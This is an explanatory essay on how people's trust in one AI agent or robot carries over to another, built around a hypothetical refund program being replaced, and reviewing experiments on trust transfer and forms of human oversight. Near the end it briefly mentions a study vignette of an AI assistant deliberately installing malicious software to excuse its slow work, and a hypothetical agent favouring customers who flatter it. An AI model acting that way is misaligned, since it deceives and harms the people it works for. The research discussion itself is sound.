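# Trusting a new AI agent on the record of an earlier one

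## What it means to trust one agent on another's record

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. It may be a robot that fetches objects, a car that parks itself, or a program built on a language model that reads a customer's complaint and issues a refund. People who have watched one agent do a job well tend to think better of the next agent in that job, and to watch it less closely, than if they had not seen the first. This is an example of trust transfer, a change in a person's trust in one agent or task that comes from seeing a different agent or task. The transfer is sometimes reasonable and sometimes a mistake, and whoever supervises the new agent has to decide which before there is much evidence about that agent.

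Suppose an online shop uses a program, agent A, to handle refunds. A reads each request, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's rules allow a refund, and pays it if they do. A has handled 2,000 refunds. Staff have checked all of them and found 10 errors, a rate of 0.5%. A's track record is this count of successes and failures on a stated task under stated conditions. The shop now replaces A with a newer program, agent B. B will take over the refunds and also issue account credits, which customers can spend on later orders. A never issued credits. How closely should the staff check B?

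The sensible amount of checking for B lies somewhere between checking it as lightly as they had come to check A and checking everything, but it is hard to say where. Checking B as lightly as A would ignore that B is a different program and that half of its job is new. Checking everything would mean throwing A's record away. That seems wasteful, since A's 2,000 checked cases surely have some bearing on how a program built for the same purpose will do with the same customers and rules.

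With AI agents, the shop will face this question again soon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps an aggregate measure of language-model capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on an analysis Epoch AI published in July 2026.

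Even a shop that ignores changes at the top of an index and stays with one supplier can face a new version every few months. According to Epoch's table, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 4.6 in February 2026, 4.7 in April and 4.8 at the end of May, with gaps of 73, 70 and 42 days. A shop with 40 refunds a day needs 50 days to collect 2,000 of them, so by the time A's record is long enough to be worth much, A's successor is probably already on sale.

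### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that an agent will do a given task successfully, which may differ from how often the agent actually succeeds. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, use nearly the same definition, a belief in a robot's competence to complete a task. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, still a standard review, define trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The narrower definition is more useful for refunds because we can compare a belief about success with the actual success rate.

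Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an agent's work without checking it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other things affect it too. Lee and See mention the operator's workload and self-confidence, and the case in which people trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. The head of a refund desk who has little faith in B may let its payments through on the Monday after a holiday because nobody is free to look at them. Another may trust B completely and still check every payment because the auditors insist. So we can't infer a supervisor's trust from the number of checks without knowing what else was going on at the time.

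Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the agent's rate of success. If the head of the desk expects B to make one error in 1,000 refunds and it makes 20, she over-trusts it. If she expects 50 and it makes five, she under-trusts it. Lee and See give an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit.

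Lee and See use two more terms that matter when one agent replaces another. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A supervisor has poor resolution if she trusts an agent that errs once in 20 cases about as much as one that errs once in 200. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and modes of a system. A supervisor with low functional specificity trusts "the refund program" as a whole, so when somebody adds credits to it, she trusts it with credits too, without anyone having decided that she should.

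### Where trust in a new agent comes from

Hoff and Bashir (2015), as summarised in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, sort the influences on trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust. Situational trust depends on the surroundings and the person's state at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of a system from past experience or the current interaction. In driving, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*, age, culture and personality affect dispositional trust, while the manoeuvre, the weather and the driver's self-confidence affect situational trust. On the refund desk, situational trust might change with a long queue or an unusually large sum.

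Learned trust has two parts. Initial learned trust exists before a person has used the system, and dynamic learned trust forms during use. On B's first morning nobody in the shop has seen it do anything, so what the staff have learned about it comes from A, from the supplier's description, or perhaps from a friend at another shop who already has it. Lee and See likewise trace a person's initial trust to past experience in similar situations, some of it as indirect as gossip. A's record shapes this initial trust, and B's own results should gradually replace it as they come in.

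Lee and See report that a person's general inclination to trust has the most influence while the situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship goes on. The amount of checking B gets in its first week may therefore depend quite heavily on who runs the desk. But trusting people are not necessarily careless. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, and say this needs further study.

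Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A's 2,000 refunds are information about A's performance. To apply that record to B, the staff normally need facts about process and purpose that connect the two agents, such as that B comes from the same supplier, runs on a later version of the same model, or follows the same written instructions. If B comes from another company and reaches its decisions by another method, A's record is weak evidence about B, however good it was. Lee and See add that trust with only one basis can be volatile. A supervisor who trusts B only because of A's error count may well give up on B at its first bad refund.

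### Three cases that people run together

It helps to lay out what the shop knows about each agent on each task.

| | Refunds | Account credits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2,000 handled, 10 errors | never tried |
| Agent B | not yet tried | not yet tried |

Only one box has any evidence in it, and the shop's question is about the bottom row.

If the shop had kept A and given it the credits, it would be dealing with *the same agent on a new task*. The staff would know the agent but not whether its skill at refunds carries over to credits. Soh and colleagues found that people's trust in a robot carries over from one task to another, and more so when the tasks are of the same kind.

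If the shop had brought in B only to handle refunds, it would have *a new agent on the same task*. The customers, rules and payment system would stay the same, and the doubt would be about B itself.

When B issues credits, the shop has *a new agent on a similar task*, and both doubts apply at once. A further difficulty is that what is hard for A may be easy for B, and the reverse. Even if the shop knew that A would have made twice as many errors on credits as on refunds, it could not double B's error rate on refunds to get B's error rate on credits. A refund can't exceed the price the customer paid, and a rule usually settles it, whereas a credit offered as an apology for a late parcel requires a judgement about how much is enough. B could be better than A at applying rules but worse at judging sums, in which case its good results on refunds would be a misleading guide to how it handles credits.

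B's job contains two of these cases, since it will handle refunds and credits side by side. A single answer to the usual question, whether the new agent is as good as the old one, will be wrong for at least part of the work unless the two tasks are about equally hard for B. After a few weeks of checked refunds, the lower left box fills up, and the credits become a question about the same agent on a new task, which is easier to answer. That is a reason to start B on refunds alone if the shop can stand the delay.

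### What people do and what the record warrants

An experimenter can measure how much A's record raises the staff's trust in B by showing people one agent at work and asking them to rate another. How much their trust *should* rise depends on B's likely error rate, which has to be estimated from counted errors, knowledge of how B differs from A, and statistics. If nine managers in ten relaxed their checks on B because A had done well, B would be no more accurate. A sound calculation of how much A's record is worth for B also doesn't predict how a manager will treat B.

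The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse how much people trust an agent with whether that trust matches its performance. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks, and concluded that the students "calibrated trust per task rather than per agent". The students' trust fell furthest, to an average of 3.10 on a five-point scale, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. But all seven measures taken after each task, including the one for success, were the students' own ratings. These ratings show that trust differed from task to task, but not whether it matched the agent's actual success rate, as calibration in the strict sense requires.

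### Forms of oversight

The oversight level is how much of an agent's work people check, whether they check it before or after the agent acts, and who does the checking. A refund desk would mostly use three forms of oversight.

With *approval before each action*, B prepares the refund and a person releases it. This can stop an error before any money leaves, but someone has to review every refund, and nearly all of them are correct. At two minutes each, 40 refunds a day take 80 minutes of staff time.

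*Sampling afterwards* is much cheaper. Staff might check one refund in 20, chosen at random. But this misses most rare errors. A sample of A's 2,000 refunds would have contained 100 cases, with about a 60% chance of including none of the 10 errors. Staff would also find any errors only after the money had been paid out.

With *monitoring and the power to interrupt*, B acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it, for instance when one account receives five credits in an hour. This works only if the person notices the problem in time. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* could have stepped in at any point in those 24 hours, but they didn't notice that anything was wrong.

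A shop can mix these methods, for example by requiring approval for B's credits and sampling its refunds. This fits an older argument by Parasuraman and others, cited by Pochampally and colleagues, that the right level of automation depends on the function rather than the system as a whole. The students in Pochampally's study also wanted something similar. Their wish to be asked first averaged 4.65 out of 5 for the email, but they did not respond the same way to a check that an assignment was ready to hand in, which had higher stakes and a result they could verify. The preference is understandable, but twenty undergraduates and one email are thin evidence for a general rule.

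How much of each form B needs depends on four factors. Task similarity is how well success on one task predicts success on another, in this case refunds and credits. Familiarity is how much experience the staff have with B, with its predecessors, or with the work itself. Criticality is how much harm an error does, including whether anyone can undo it. The shop can cancel a mistaken credit until the customer spends it, but may not be able to recover money sent to a bank account. Risk tolerance is the chance of a given harm that the people in charge will accept. Two shops with the same agent, record and customers may reasonably differ about it.

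## From one task to another: experiments with the same agent

If the shop keeps agent A and has it handle credits as well as refunds, how far will the staff's trust extend to the new task? Researchers have tested roughly this situation several times, mostly with robots, and their results don't all agree.

### A household robot and a simulated car

Soh and colleagues recruited 32 people, with an average age of 24, on a university campus. In a lab resembling a studio apartment, they watched a Fetch robot, a mobile machine with an arm, do two kinds of household work. It picked up and placed objects such as a bottle of soda or a lemon, and found its way around the room. In a separate part of the experiment, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car, which either parked or dealt with lane merges, T-junctions and roundabouts.

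Each participant first sorted the 12 tasks for that robot into four equal groups, by kind of task and by difficulty, so the participants themselves decided which tasks were similar. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust that the robot could do each of three test tasks. Next they watched it either succeed at both or fail at both of two tasks from one group, and then rated the test tasks again. One test task came from the group they had just watched, another was the same kind of task at a different difficulty, and the third was a different kind of task at the same difficulty.

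Soh and colleagues kept the failures mild because a catastrophe might have destroyed all trust in the robot. The Fetch robot missed its grip or went to the wrong place. The car stopped short of the parking space, or drove off the road and halted.

The researchers calculated two figures from the ratings. *Trust distance* is the difference between a person's trust in the agent to do the task she just watched and her trust in it to do a test task. *Trust change* is the difference between her ratings of a test task in the first and second questionnaires. Both are absolute differences.

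For the household robot, trust distance averaged 0.28 points between tasks of the same kind and 1.78 points between tasks of different kinds. Someone who gave the robot a 6 for picking up a bottle would give it about a 6 for picking up a can, but might rate it almost two points higher or lower for crossing the room. The driving results had the same pattern. Trust also changed more for tasks of the kind the participant had watched.

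Trust distance alone does not establish transfer, because people may rate bottles and cans alike before the robot has moved. The change in ratings is better evidence. Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed by more than zero for tasks of the other kind, and conclude that some trust transfers between the two kinds. That test seems to me too easy to pass.

Because the changes in rating were measured by size and not direction, none could be negative, and anybody who wavered between a 5 and a 6 pushed the average above zero. No group gave both sets of ratings without watching the robot, which would have shown how much of the average came from wavering. The comparison between the two kinds of task is more reliable, since wavering should affect both about equally.

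Trust gained from a success also carried over more from hard tasks to easier ones than from easy tasks to harder ones. In the driving simulation, the trust distance after a success was 1.25 points to easier tasks and 2.43 to harder ones. Soh and colleagues report the same asymmetry for the household robot. However, the averages in their text (2.0 for easier tasks, 0.5 for harder ones) contradict both their conclusion and their chart, and were probably swapped by mistake.

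The asymmetry makes sense, because a car that can reverse into a space between other cars can probably drive forwards into an empty lot, while the opposite inference is much riskier. One would expect failures to work the other way round, with failure on an easy task greatly reducing trust in the robot on hard ones. One participant reasoned this way, doubting that a robot that had failed to get around a stationary object could follow a moving one. Ratings after failures leaned in that direction, but the result was not statistically significant. Only about half the participants saw failures, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

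If the staff think credits are harder than refunds, A's good record on refunds should raise their trust in it with credits less than a good record on credits would raise their trust in it with refunds. Asking them how much they trust A in general wouldn't reveal this. Soh and colleagues also gave their participants a standard questionnaire about overall trust in the robot. Scores on it correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in the robot on tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in it on the other kind, so they built mathematical models in which trust varies by task. Their evidence comes from only two demonstrations per robot, though, and the people watching had nothing at stake.

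### Ability and intention

An agent may be able to do a job and still pursue aims its supervisor doesn't share. A could calculate every credit correctly by its own standards and still be far more generous than the shop's owner would like. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked whether people carry over their judgments of ability and intention separately.

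The researchers ran an online game with 400 people and a simulated drone. They told half the participants their partner was a robot and the other half it was another human player, though software made the decisions in both cases. The drone first searched for targets by taking photographs in different kinds of weather. Some participants had a capable drone, which succeeded every time in clear weather and 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. Others had one that succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Some drones took risks to find more targets, and others were cautious. In each of five searches, the participant either let the drone choose where to go or gave up three points to take over, and then saw the outcome.

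The game then moved on to mapping and fire-fighting, without showing any outcomes. Mapping needed the same ability as searching, taking photographs in bad weather, but a different choice, between covering a wide area and making an accurate map. Fire-fighting needed a new ability but offered the same choice between a safe option and a risky one. If people carry over their judgments of ability and intention separately, their judgments of the drone's ability should change less when they go from searching to mapping, and their judgments of its willingness to take risks should change less when they go from searching to fire-fighting.

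Xie and colleagues found this pattern among the 200 people who thought they had a robot partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, judgments of ability shifted by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Judgments of risk-taking shifted by 0.22 and 0.16 for the same pairs of tasks. The differences between the two shifts are small, 0.03 for ability and 0.06 for risk-taking, but they go in the predicted directions.

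Judgments of ability and intention also mattered separately when people decided whether to hand over control. Participants who preferred risk delegated more to a drone they thought also preferred risk, while cautious participants delegated less to such a drone. A statistical model that used only overall trust predicted these decisions less well than one that also used the judgments of ability and intention.

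In an experiment at the University of Maryland, reported in *Trust transfer between contexts*, Buntain and Golbeck (2015) had people play an investment game with three partners, five rounds with each. In every round the participant received $10 in game money and could invest any part of it. The game tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to give back. One partner always returned slightly more than the participant had put in. Another never returned anything, and the third was generous for two rounds and then kept everything. The participants didn't know that all three partners were programs.

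The participants then had to pick one of the three as a teammate for a version of Battleship, a game in which players hunt for ships hidden on a grid. Of the 175 who knew only about the investment game, 160 picked the generous partner. Other participants also saw each partner's supposed win rate in earlier Battleship games. Across the four versions of this condition, 415 out of 494 (84%) still picked the generous partner. In one version the win rates were 67%, 80% and 91%. When the generous partner had the lowest of these, 44 out of 56 people still chose it.

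Buntain and Golbeck conclude that trust from an earlier context influences people more than objective data about performance. In their model of the choices, money returned had a weight of 3.1 and win rate a weight of 0.47, though such weights depend on the scales used for the two quantities. But the rules of their Battleship game made it more sensible to favour partners who had returned more money than their conclusion suggests. Players could secretly fire on their own teammate's ships, and a player whose teammate didn't survive kept the whole prize. One participant fired on a teammate in revenge for being treated badly in the first game. A partner's honesty with money was therefore relevant evidence about how that partner would behave as a teammate. The experiment is good evidence that trust in somebody's intentions carries over between two games in which intentions matter, but weaker evidence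 that a supervisor would ignore the error count of a program she doesn't suspect of cheating.

### When the setting changes too

Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, expected people's trust in a robot to carry over from one task to another, but mostly found no such transfer. In the first of their three studies, 26 of the 51 people analysed spent three minutes in virtual reality aboard a spaceship orbiting Mars, where they sent a robot to repair damaged "radioactive" tubes. They then moved to a virtual warehouse where the same robot stood idle. For each of ten warehouse jobs, they rated the robot's capability and their trust in it from 1 to 5, and decided whether to give it the job. The other 25 went to the warehouse without having seen the robot work.

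Working with the robot on the spaceship made almost no difference to people's trust in it in the warehouse. The median trust rating, averaged over the ten jobs, was 3.40 for people who had worked with the robot and 3.30 for people who hadn't. Perhaps people already assume that robots work, so watching one work tells them nothing new. To test this, Law and colleagues ran 29 more people with a faulty robot. They introduced it as a prototype, and during the tutorial it announced the wrong destination, denied that a damaged tube was damaged, got its welder stuck and claimed to be repairing a tube it had already repaired. This group's median trust rating in the warehouse was 3.35.

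These failures were mild, however. The robot made all its mistakes in the tutorial, recovered from each, and then worked normally during the mission. A participant could reasonably have concluded that the prototype had some early problems that were now fixed.

One job, "fix broken equipment", was an exception in both studies. Median trust in the robot for this job was 2 among people who had never seen it at work, 3 among those who had seen the faulty one and 3.5 among those who had seen the working one. Law and colleagues suggest that people on the spaceship had learned that the robot had a welder, which isn't obvious when it stands still. But repairing equipment was also the warehouse job most like repairing tubes, so trust could equally have transferred between similar tasks, which was the effect they were looking for.

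For the third study, Law and colleagues showed 52 people online videos of the robot doing warehouse jobs. After each video, the participants rated the robot on a different job that they hadn't seen it do. For example, they might watch it fix equipment and then rate it on closing boxes with a drill. Later they said how similar the two jobs were. Overall, similarity had no significant relation to trust. When the researchers looked at each participant separately, trust rose with similarity for 12 people, fell for 23 and did neither for 17. They conclude that transfer depends on the individual's background and judgment, and not on properties of the task or the environment.

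### Why the results disagree

The design matters more than sample size. Soh and colleagues found clear effects with fewer people than Law and colleagues had in their first study, but they compared each person's ratings with her own earlier ones, which removes much of the difference between trusting people and wary ones. Law and colleagues compared two separate groups. With about 25 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, so they could easily have missed a moderate amount of transfer.

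Another possibility is that the researchers and the participants disagreed about which tasks were alike. Law and colleagues decided that patrolling a warehouse for open boxes resembled patrolling a spaceship for broken tubes, and they acknowledge that participants may have grouped the jobs differently. In the experiment by Soh and colleagues, the participants grouped the tasks. Such a disagreement might explain the first two null results, but it can't explain the third, in which the participants judged similarity themselves.

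The third study has a different weakness, which is that participants rated each unseen job only once, after the video. A participant may think drilling is quite similar to fixing equipment but very hard for a robot. If the video raised her trust in the robot's drilling from 1 to 2, the study would record high similarity and low trust, and her rating would count against transfer even though transfer had happened. The individual patterns are even less reliable, because each is based on only four pairs of jobs. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so some of the split between the 12, the 23 and the 17 is probably due to chance.

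The remaining factor is the change of setting. Soh and colleagues kept the robot in one apartment, while Law and colleagues moved it from a spaceship to a warehouse. People plausibly treat a robot's record as partly specific to the place where the robot earned it. But the move changed the tasks along with the setting, and the third study was set entirely in the warehouse, so the three studies can't isolate the effect of setting. Isolating it would require asking people about the same task in both places.

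On balance, the evidence favors transfer of trust between tasks within a single setting when people consider those tasks similar. The null results are a reason for caution about broader claims, but they don't show that a robot's past performance has no effect on trust once it moves to another setting.

### One AI partner, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the shop's situation. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed data from 240 adults in the United States. Each participant worked with one simulated AI assistant on ten trials of each of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The order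 of the tasks varied between participants.

In each trial, participants either answered the problem themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct solution. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next problem right. Biswas and colleagues collected 7,200 decisions about whether to delegate, along with a record of what participants believed about the assistant when they made each decision.

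A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher (a coefficient of 0.296, with a standard error of 0.043). Part of this may not be transfer, because some people think well of AI whatever it does and give high estimates both times. Biswas and colleagues report a check in their appendix that compared each person only with herself. The coefficient fell to 0.041 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

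That check probably errs in the other direction, by understating carryover. A participant who for no particular reason begins her second task with an unusually high estimate is likely to finish it with a somewhat high one too. If she then begins the third task at her normal level, the calculation includes a drop between the two tasks that hides some of the real carryover.

A third figure avoids both problems, because each person's first task was random. For every 10 points of actual accuracy in the previous task, the next starting estimate was about 0.9 points higher. So people who had just seen the assistant get 90% of the picture questions right began the next task roughly 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. This looks like real but small transfer. However, the assistant was always bad at grammar and good at pictures, so the figure doesn't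 separate the effect of its accuracy from the effect of the task.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as a departure from rationality, on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, because a system's success at one job can be some evidence about how it will do at others. How much carryover is reasonable depends on how closely the system's success rates on different tasks are correlated in practice, and in this experiment a script fixed that correlation in advance.

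Within each task, people learned from what they saw, but slowly. At the start, Biswas and colleagues asked the participants what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. From the replies they worked out how firmly each person held her initial estimate, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier trials, *n*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the change that should follow the *t*-th answer:

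change = (outcome − current estimate) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 60% with *n* = 9 should rise by 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points, after a first correct answer. On average, participants moved about half as far as they should have under the formula (a slope of 0.52, or 0.47 to 0.49 under looser rules about whose replies to include). An expectation carried over from an earlier task would therefore fade more slowly than it should.

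These beliefs affected whether people delegated. An estimate 10 points higher was associated with about 20% higher odds of delegating, so someone who would otherwise have delegated half the time would do so about 54% or 55% of the time. With beliefs about the assistant held constant, 10 extra points of confidence in one's own ability were associated with about 14% lower odds of delegating.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how much transfer matters for reliance. If 10 points of belief at the end of one task become 3 at the start of the next, someone who would have delegated half the time will delegate a little over 51% of the time. Pochampally and colleagues cite research on such path-dependent expectations as a sign that early interactions disproportionately shape later delegation. The figures from Biswas and colleagues suggest a much weaker effect, at least over ten trials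 with immediate feedback. Participants' general attitude to automation made more difference to their starting estimates, which were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation.

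## From one agent to another: experiments on spillover

In the experiments so far, the agent mostly stayed the same while its tasks changed. When B takes over A's refunds, the agent changes instead. Researchers often call this kind of trust transfer spillover. A's good record might raise the staff's expectations of B. It might also raise the standard they judge B by, so that B looks worse by comparison. Researchers have found signs of both effects.

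### A parked car and a delivery drone

Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, recruited 600 people online and showed them an animated video of a self-driving car parking successfully between four cones. Before and after the video, half of them rated a truck that also had to park, and the other half rated a drone carrying luggage through a city. On a scale from 1 to 7, they said whether they could trust the truck or drone (general trust) and whether they thought it would succeed at its task (task-specific trust).

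Both kinds of trust in the second device rose in every version of the experiment. The researchers reported a partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor after allowing for the others, of 0.12 for general trust and 0.11 for task-specific trust. Based on their test statistics, the average rises were about 0.37 and 0.34 standard deviations of the individual changes. These effects are modest but very clear in a sample of 600.

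Unlike Soh and colleagues, Okuoka and colleagues kept the direction of each change in rating, so random changes would not have produced a rise. The instructions might have produced one, though, because the researchers showed example scenes of success and failure while explaining the tasks. Participants therefore gave their first ratings soon after watching a vehicle fail, and some of the later rise may be recovery from that. The experiment had no group that rated the second device twice without watching the car parking, so we can't tell how much.

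The researchers also didn't check whether participants realised that the second device was a different one. Someone who mistook the blue truck for the light blue car would have thought they were rating the same agent again. But probably nobody mistook the drone for the car, and trust in the drone rose about as much as trust in the truck.

Oddly, the similarity of the two devices made no significant difference to either kind of trust (partial eta squared below 0.001 in both cases). With 300 people in each group, the result for general trust is compatible with a difference of at most about 0.16 standard deviations. Soh and colleagues, by contrast, found far more transfer between similar tasks than between dissimilar ones. Perhaps the participants in this experiment, as in the work of Law and colleagues, did not group things as the researchers did. Some regarded both tasks as automatic driving,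 and one wrote, "I thought the drone would also work well because the parking was smooth."

The experiment also varied who seemed to be in control. A third of the participants saw only the devices. Another third saw an animated character, called Yellow or Blue, which floated above the car and then moved to the second device. The rest saw a different character on each device, with its own name, colour and voice. General trust in the second device rose more when one character moved between the devices than when each had its own. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.012, or about 0.27 standard deviations between the two groups.

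Okuoka and colleagues conclude that separate identities hold back transfer, but the shared character may equally have helped it, since neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no character. The characters made no significant difference to task-specific trust (partial eta squared 0.005). Perhaps identity affects how people feel about a machine more than what they expect it to get right, but the two effects are small and similar in size, and the researchers did not test whether they differ.

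The car parked successfully in every version, so the experiment can't show whether a crash would have lowered trust in the truck or the drone, or whether separate characters would have prevented this.

### A bad agent can make the next one look better

In another experiment, trust moved in the opposite direction. Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021), in *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents*, had 35 people, mostly students, answer two sets of 50 general-knowledge questions, each with nine possible answers. As the participant moved the cursor over the answers, an agent with an animated face reacted to each one, with responses ranging from a vigorous nod and a big smile to a shake of the head and a frown. A cooperative agent gave its strongest nod to the correct answer on 80% of the questions, and an uncooperative one did so on 20%. Participants worked with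 a different agent in each set. Some had two cooperative agents, some two uncooperative ones, and others one of each, in either order.

People trusted a cooperative agent more if their other agent was uncooperative than if both were cooperative. Those who had two cooperative agents trusted the first more than the second. The researchers conclude that trust in an agent depends on the other agents a person has used. If this also holds on a refund desk, a mediocre B will look good after a bad A, and a B as good as an excellent A may still disappoint.

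The timing of the ratings probably matters. Participants filled in the same trust questionnaire before the first set, between the sets and after the second, and rated both faces each time, including any they had not yet worked with. Moradinezhad and Solovey concentrate on the third questionnaire, when participants had used both agents and could compare them directly. The second is closer to B's first morning, when the staff know A well but have not worked with B. Okuoka and colleagues measured trust in the second device at about that stage, before participants had watched it do its task, and found that success carried over. The two results are compatible, because A's success may raise expectations of B at first and then make B's mistakes look worse.

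That explanation is a guess, based partly on a small experiment with only eight or nine people in each of the four combinations. Moradinezhad and Solovey also cite earlier work on traveller-information systems, in which a poor start could keep trust in a system low even after its accuracy improved. If both findings are right, a shop with a bad refund program might win back its staff's trust sooner by replacing the program than by repairing it, even if the new program made as many errors as the repaired one.

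### When one failure counts against other agents

Contrast can help a new agent after a bad one, but several researchers have found that one system's failure counts against others. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) ran a survey experiment in which people did various tasks with the help of algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that this happens through "human-AI collective efficacy", presumably a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. If so, a bad experience with A would make the staff doubt the whole idea of handling refunds with AI.

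*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In the first, participants read a news story about a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy, whose home care allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated it. Half read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

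The gap appeared again in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Across the studies it ranged from roughly half a point to a full point, in most cases between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all much the same. In one study, participants rated algorithms doing such work as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people doing it (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI made no difference to the gap, but it was wider among people who felt more discomfort with new technology.

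The gap may overstate the spillover, because some of it would exist without any transfer if participants thought poorly of algorithms from the start. Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so their answers don't show what people expect of a second algorithm when the first has done nothing wrong. In several studies the researchers told people that 35% to 40% of such calculations are wrong on average, but they didn't give separate figures for algorithms and people.

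Another of their studies avoids this problem. Some participants read that different states rely on different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. They rated the second algorithm's likelihood of error at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who read about the same failure without this explanation. Both groups were judging an algorithm, so a general dislike of algorithms can't explain the difference of 0.64 points, about half a standard deviation. The explanation stated outright that the algorithms were hard to group together, so some participants may have given the answer it implied. The study is still the paper's best evidence that the first failure influenced expectations of the second algorithm, because the influence weakened when people had less reason to think the two were alike.

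Longoni and colleagues regard the spillover as an overgeneralisation, because government agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own. The shop's case is different if B runs on a later version of A's model. B could then easily share a fault found in A, and staff would have good reason to suspect it.

Longoni and colleagues also report that human oversight removes the effect. Participants rated the likelihood of error at 5.39 when they imagined an algorithm making the final decision, and at 4.30 when the algorithm made only a first calculation and a person decided. But in the second case participants were judging a joint process, and they may have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes while thinking no better of the algorithm. If the shop required a person to approve every refund, its staff might likewise feel comfortable with the process without trusting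 B.

They mention a case close to the shop's business, in which the retailer Best Buy hired The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored customers' shopping behaviour and limited what they could return. The algorithm wrongly banned many customers from returning goods, and the class action that followed also targeted other companies that had automated their refund policies. The case illustrates how one program's failure can become expensive for firms that use another, though it doesn't measure trust, since lawyers have their own reasons for adding defendants.

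### Misconduct and the double standard

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) examined what happens when an agent appears to act badly on purpose, rather than making a wrong calculation that casts doubt on its ability. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind with work. A comparison group read that the assistant had installed ordinary software in the normal way, so the study had a baseline without wrongdoing, unlike the studies by Longoni and colleagues.

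In the first study, with 720 people, the assistant's misconduct made participants think worse of it and of its whole group, whether that was chatbot assistants or human assistants. They thought the group was more likely to act immorally, less likely to act morally and less deserving of moral concern. The spillover did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

In the second study, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still counted against all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not count against all humans when Ezal was human, which is the double standard of the title. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than they see other people. Longoni and colleagues give the same explanation.

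Unlike in the first study, the researchers named the assistant in the second and also widened the group from assistants to all AIs or all humans, so we can't tell what effect the name had by itself. Judging all humans by one office worker is a much bigger leap than judging personal assistants by one of them, and this alone might explain why the human spillover disappeared. The spillover to AIs persisted despite both changes, which is more striking.

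These are moral judgments, and thinking poorly of an AI's morals is different from expecting it to get a refund wrong. But Xie and colleagues found that people's judgments of a drone's intentions affected whether they handed control to it. If staff caught A paying refunds to customers who had flattered it, they might well watch B for the same weakness, even if B's arithmetic was perfect.

### Do failures spread further than successes?

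A failure by A may lower trust in B more than a success by A raises it. The figures seem at first to support this. In the study by Longoni and colleagues, the part of the failure's influence that depended on similarity was about half a standard deviation. In the experiment by Okuoka and colleagues, the effect of the successful parking was a little over a third of a standard deviation.

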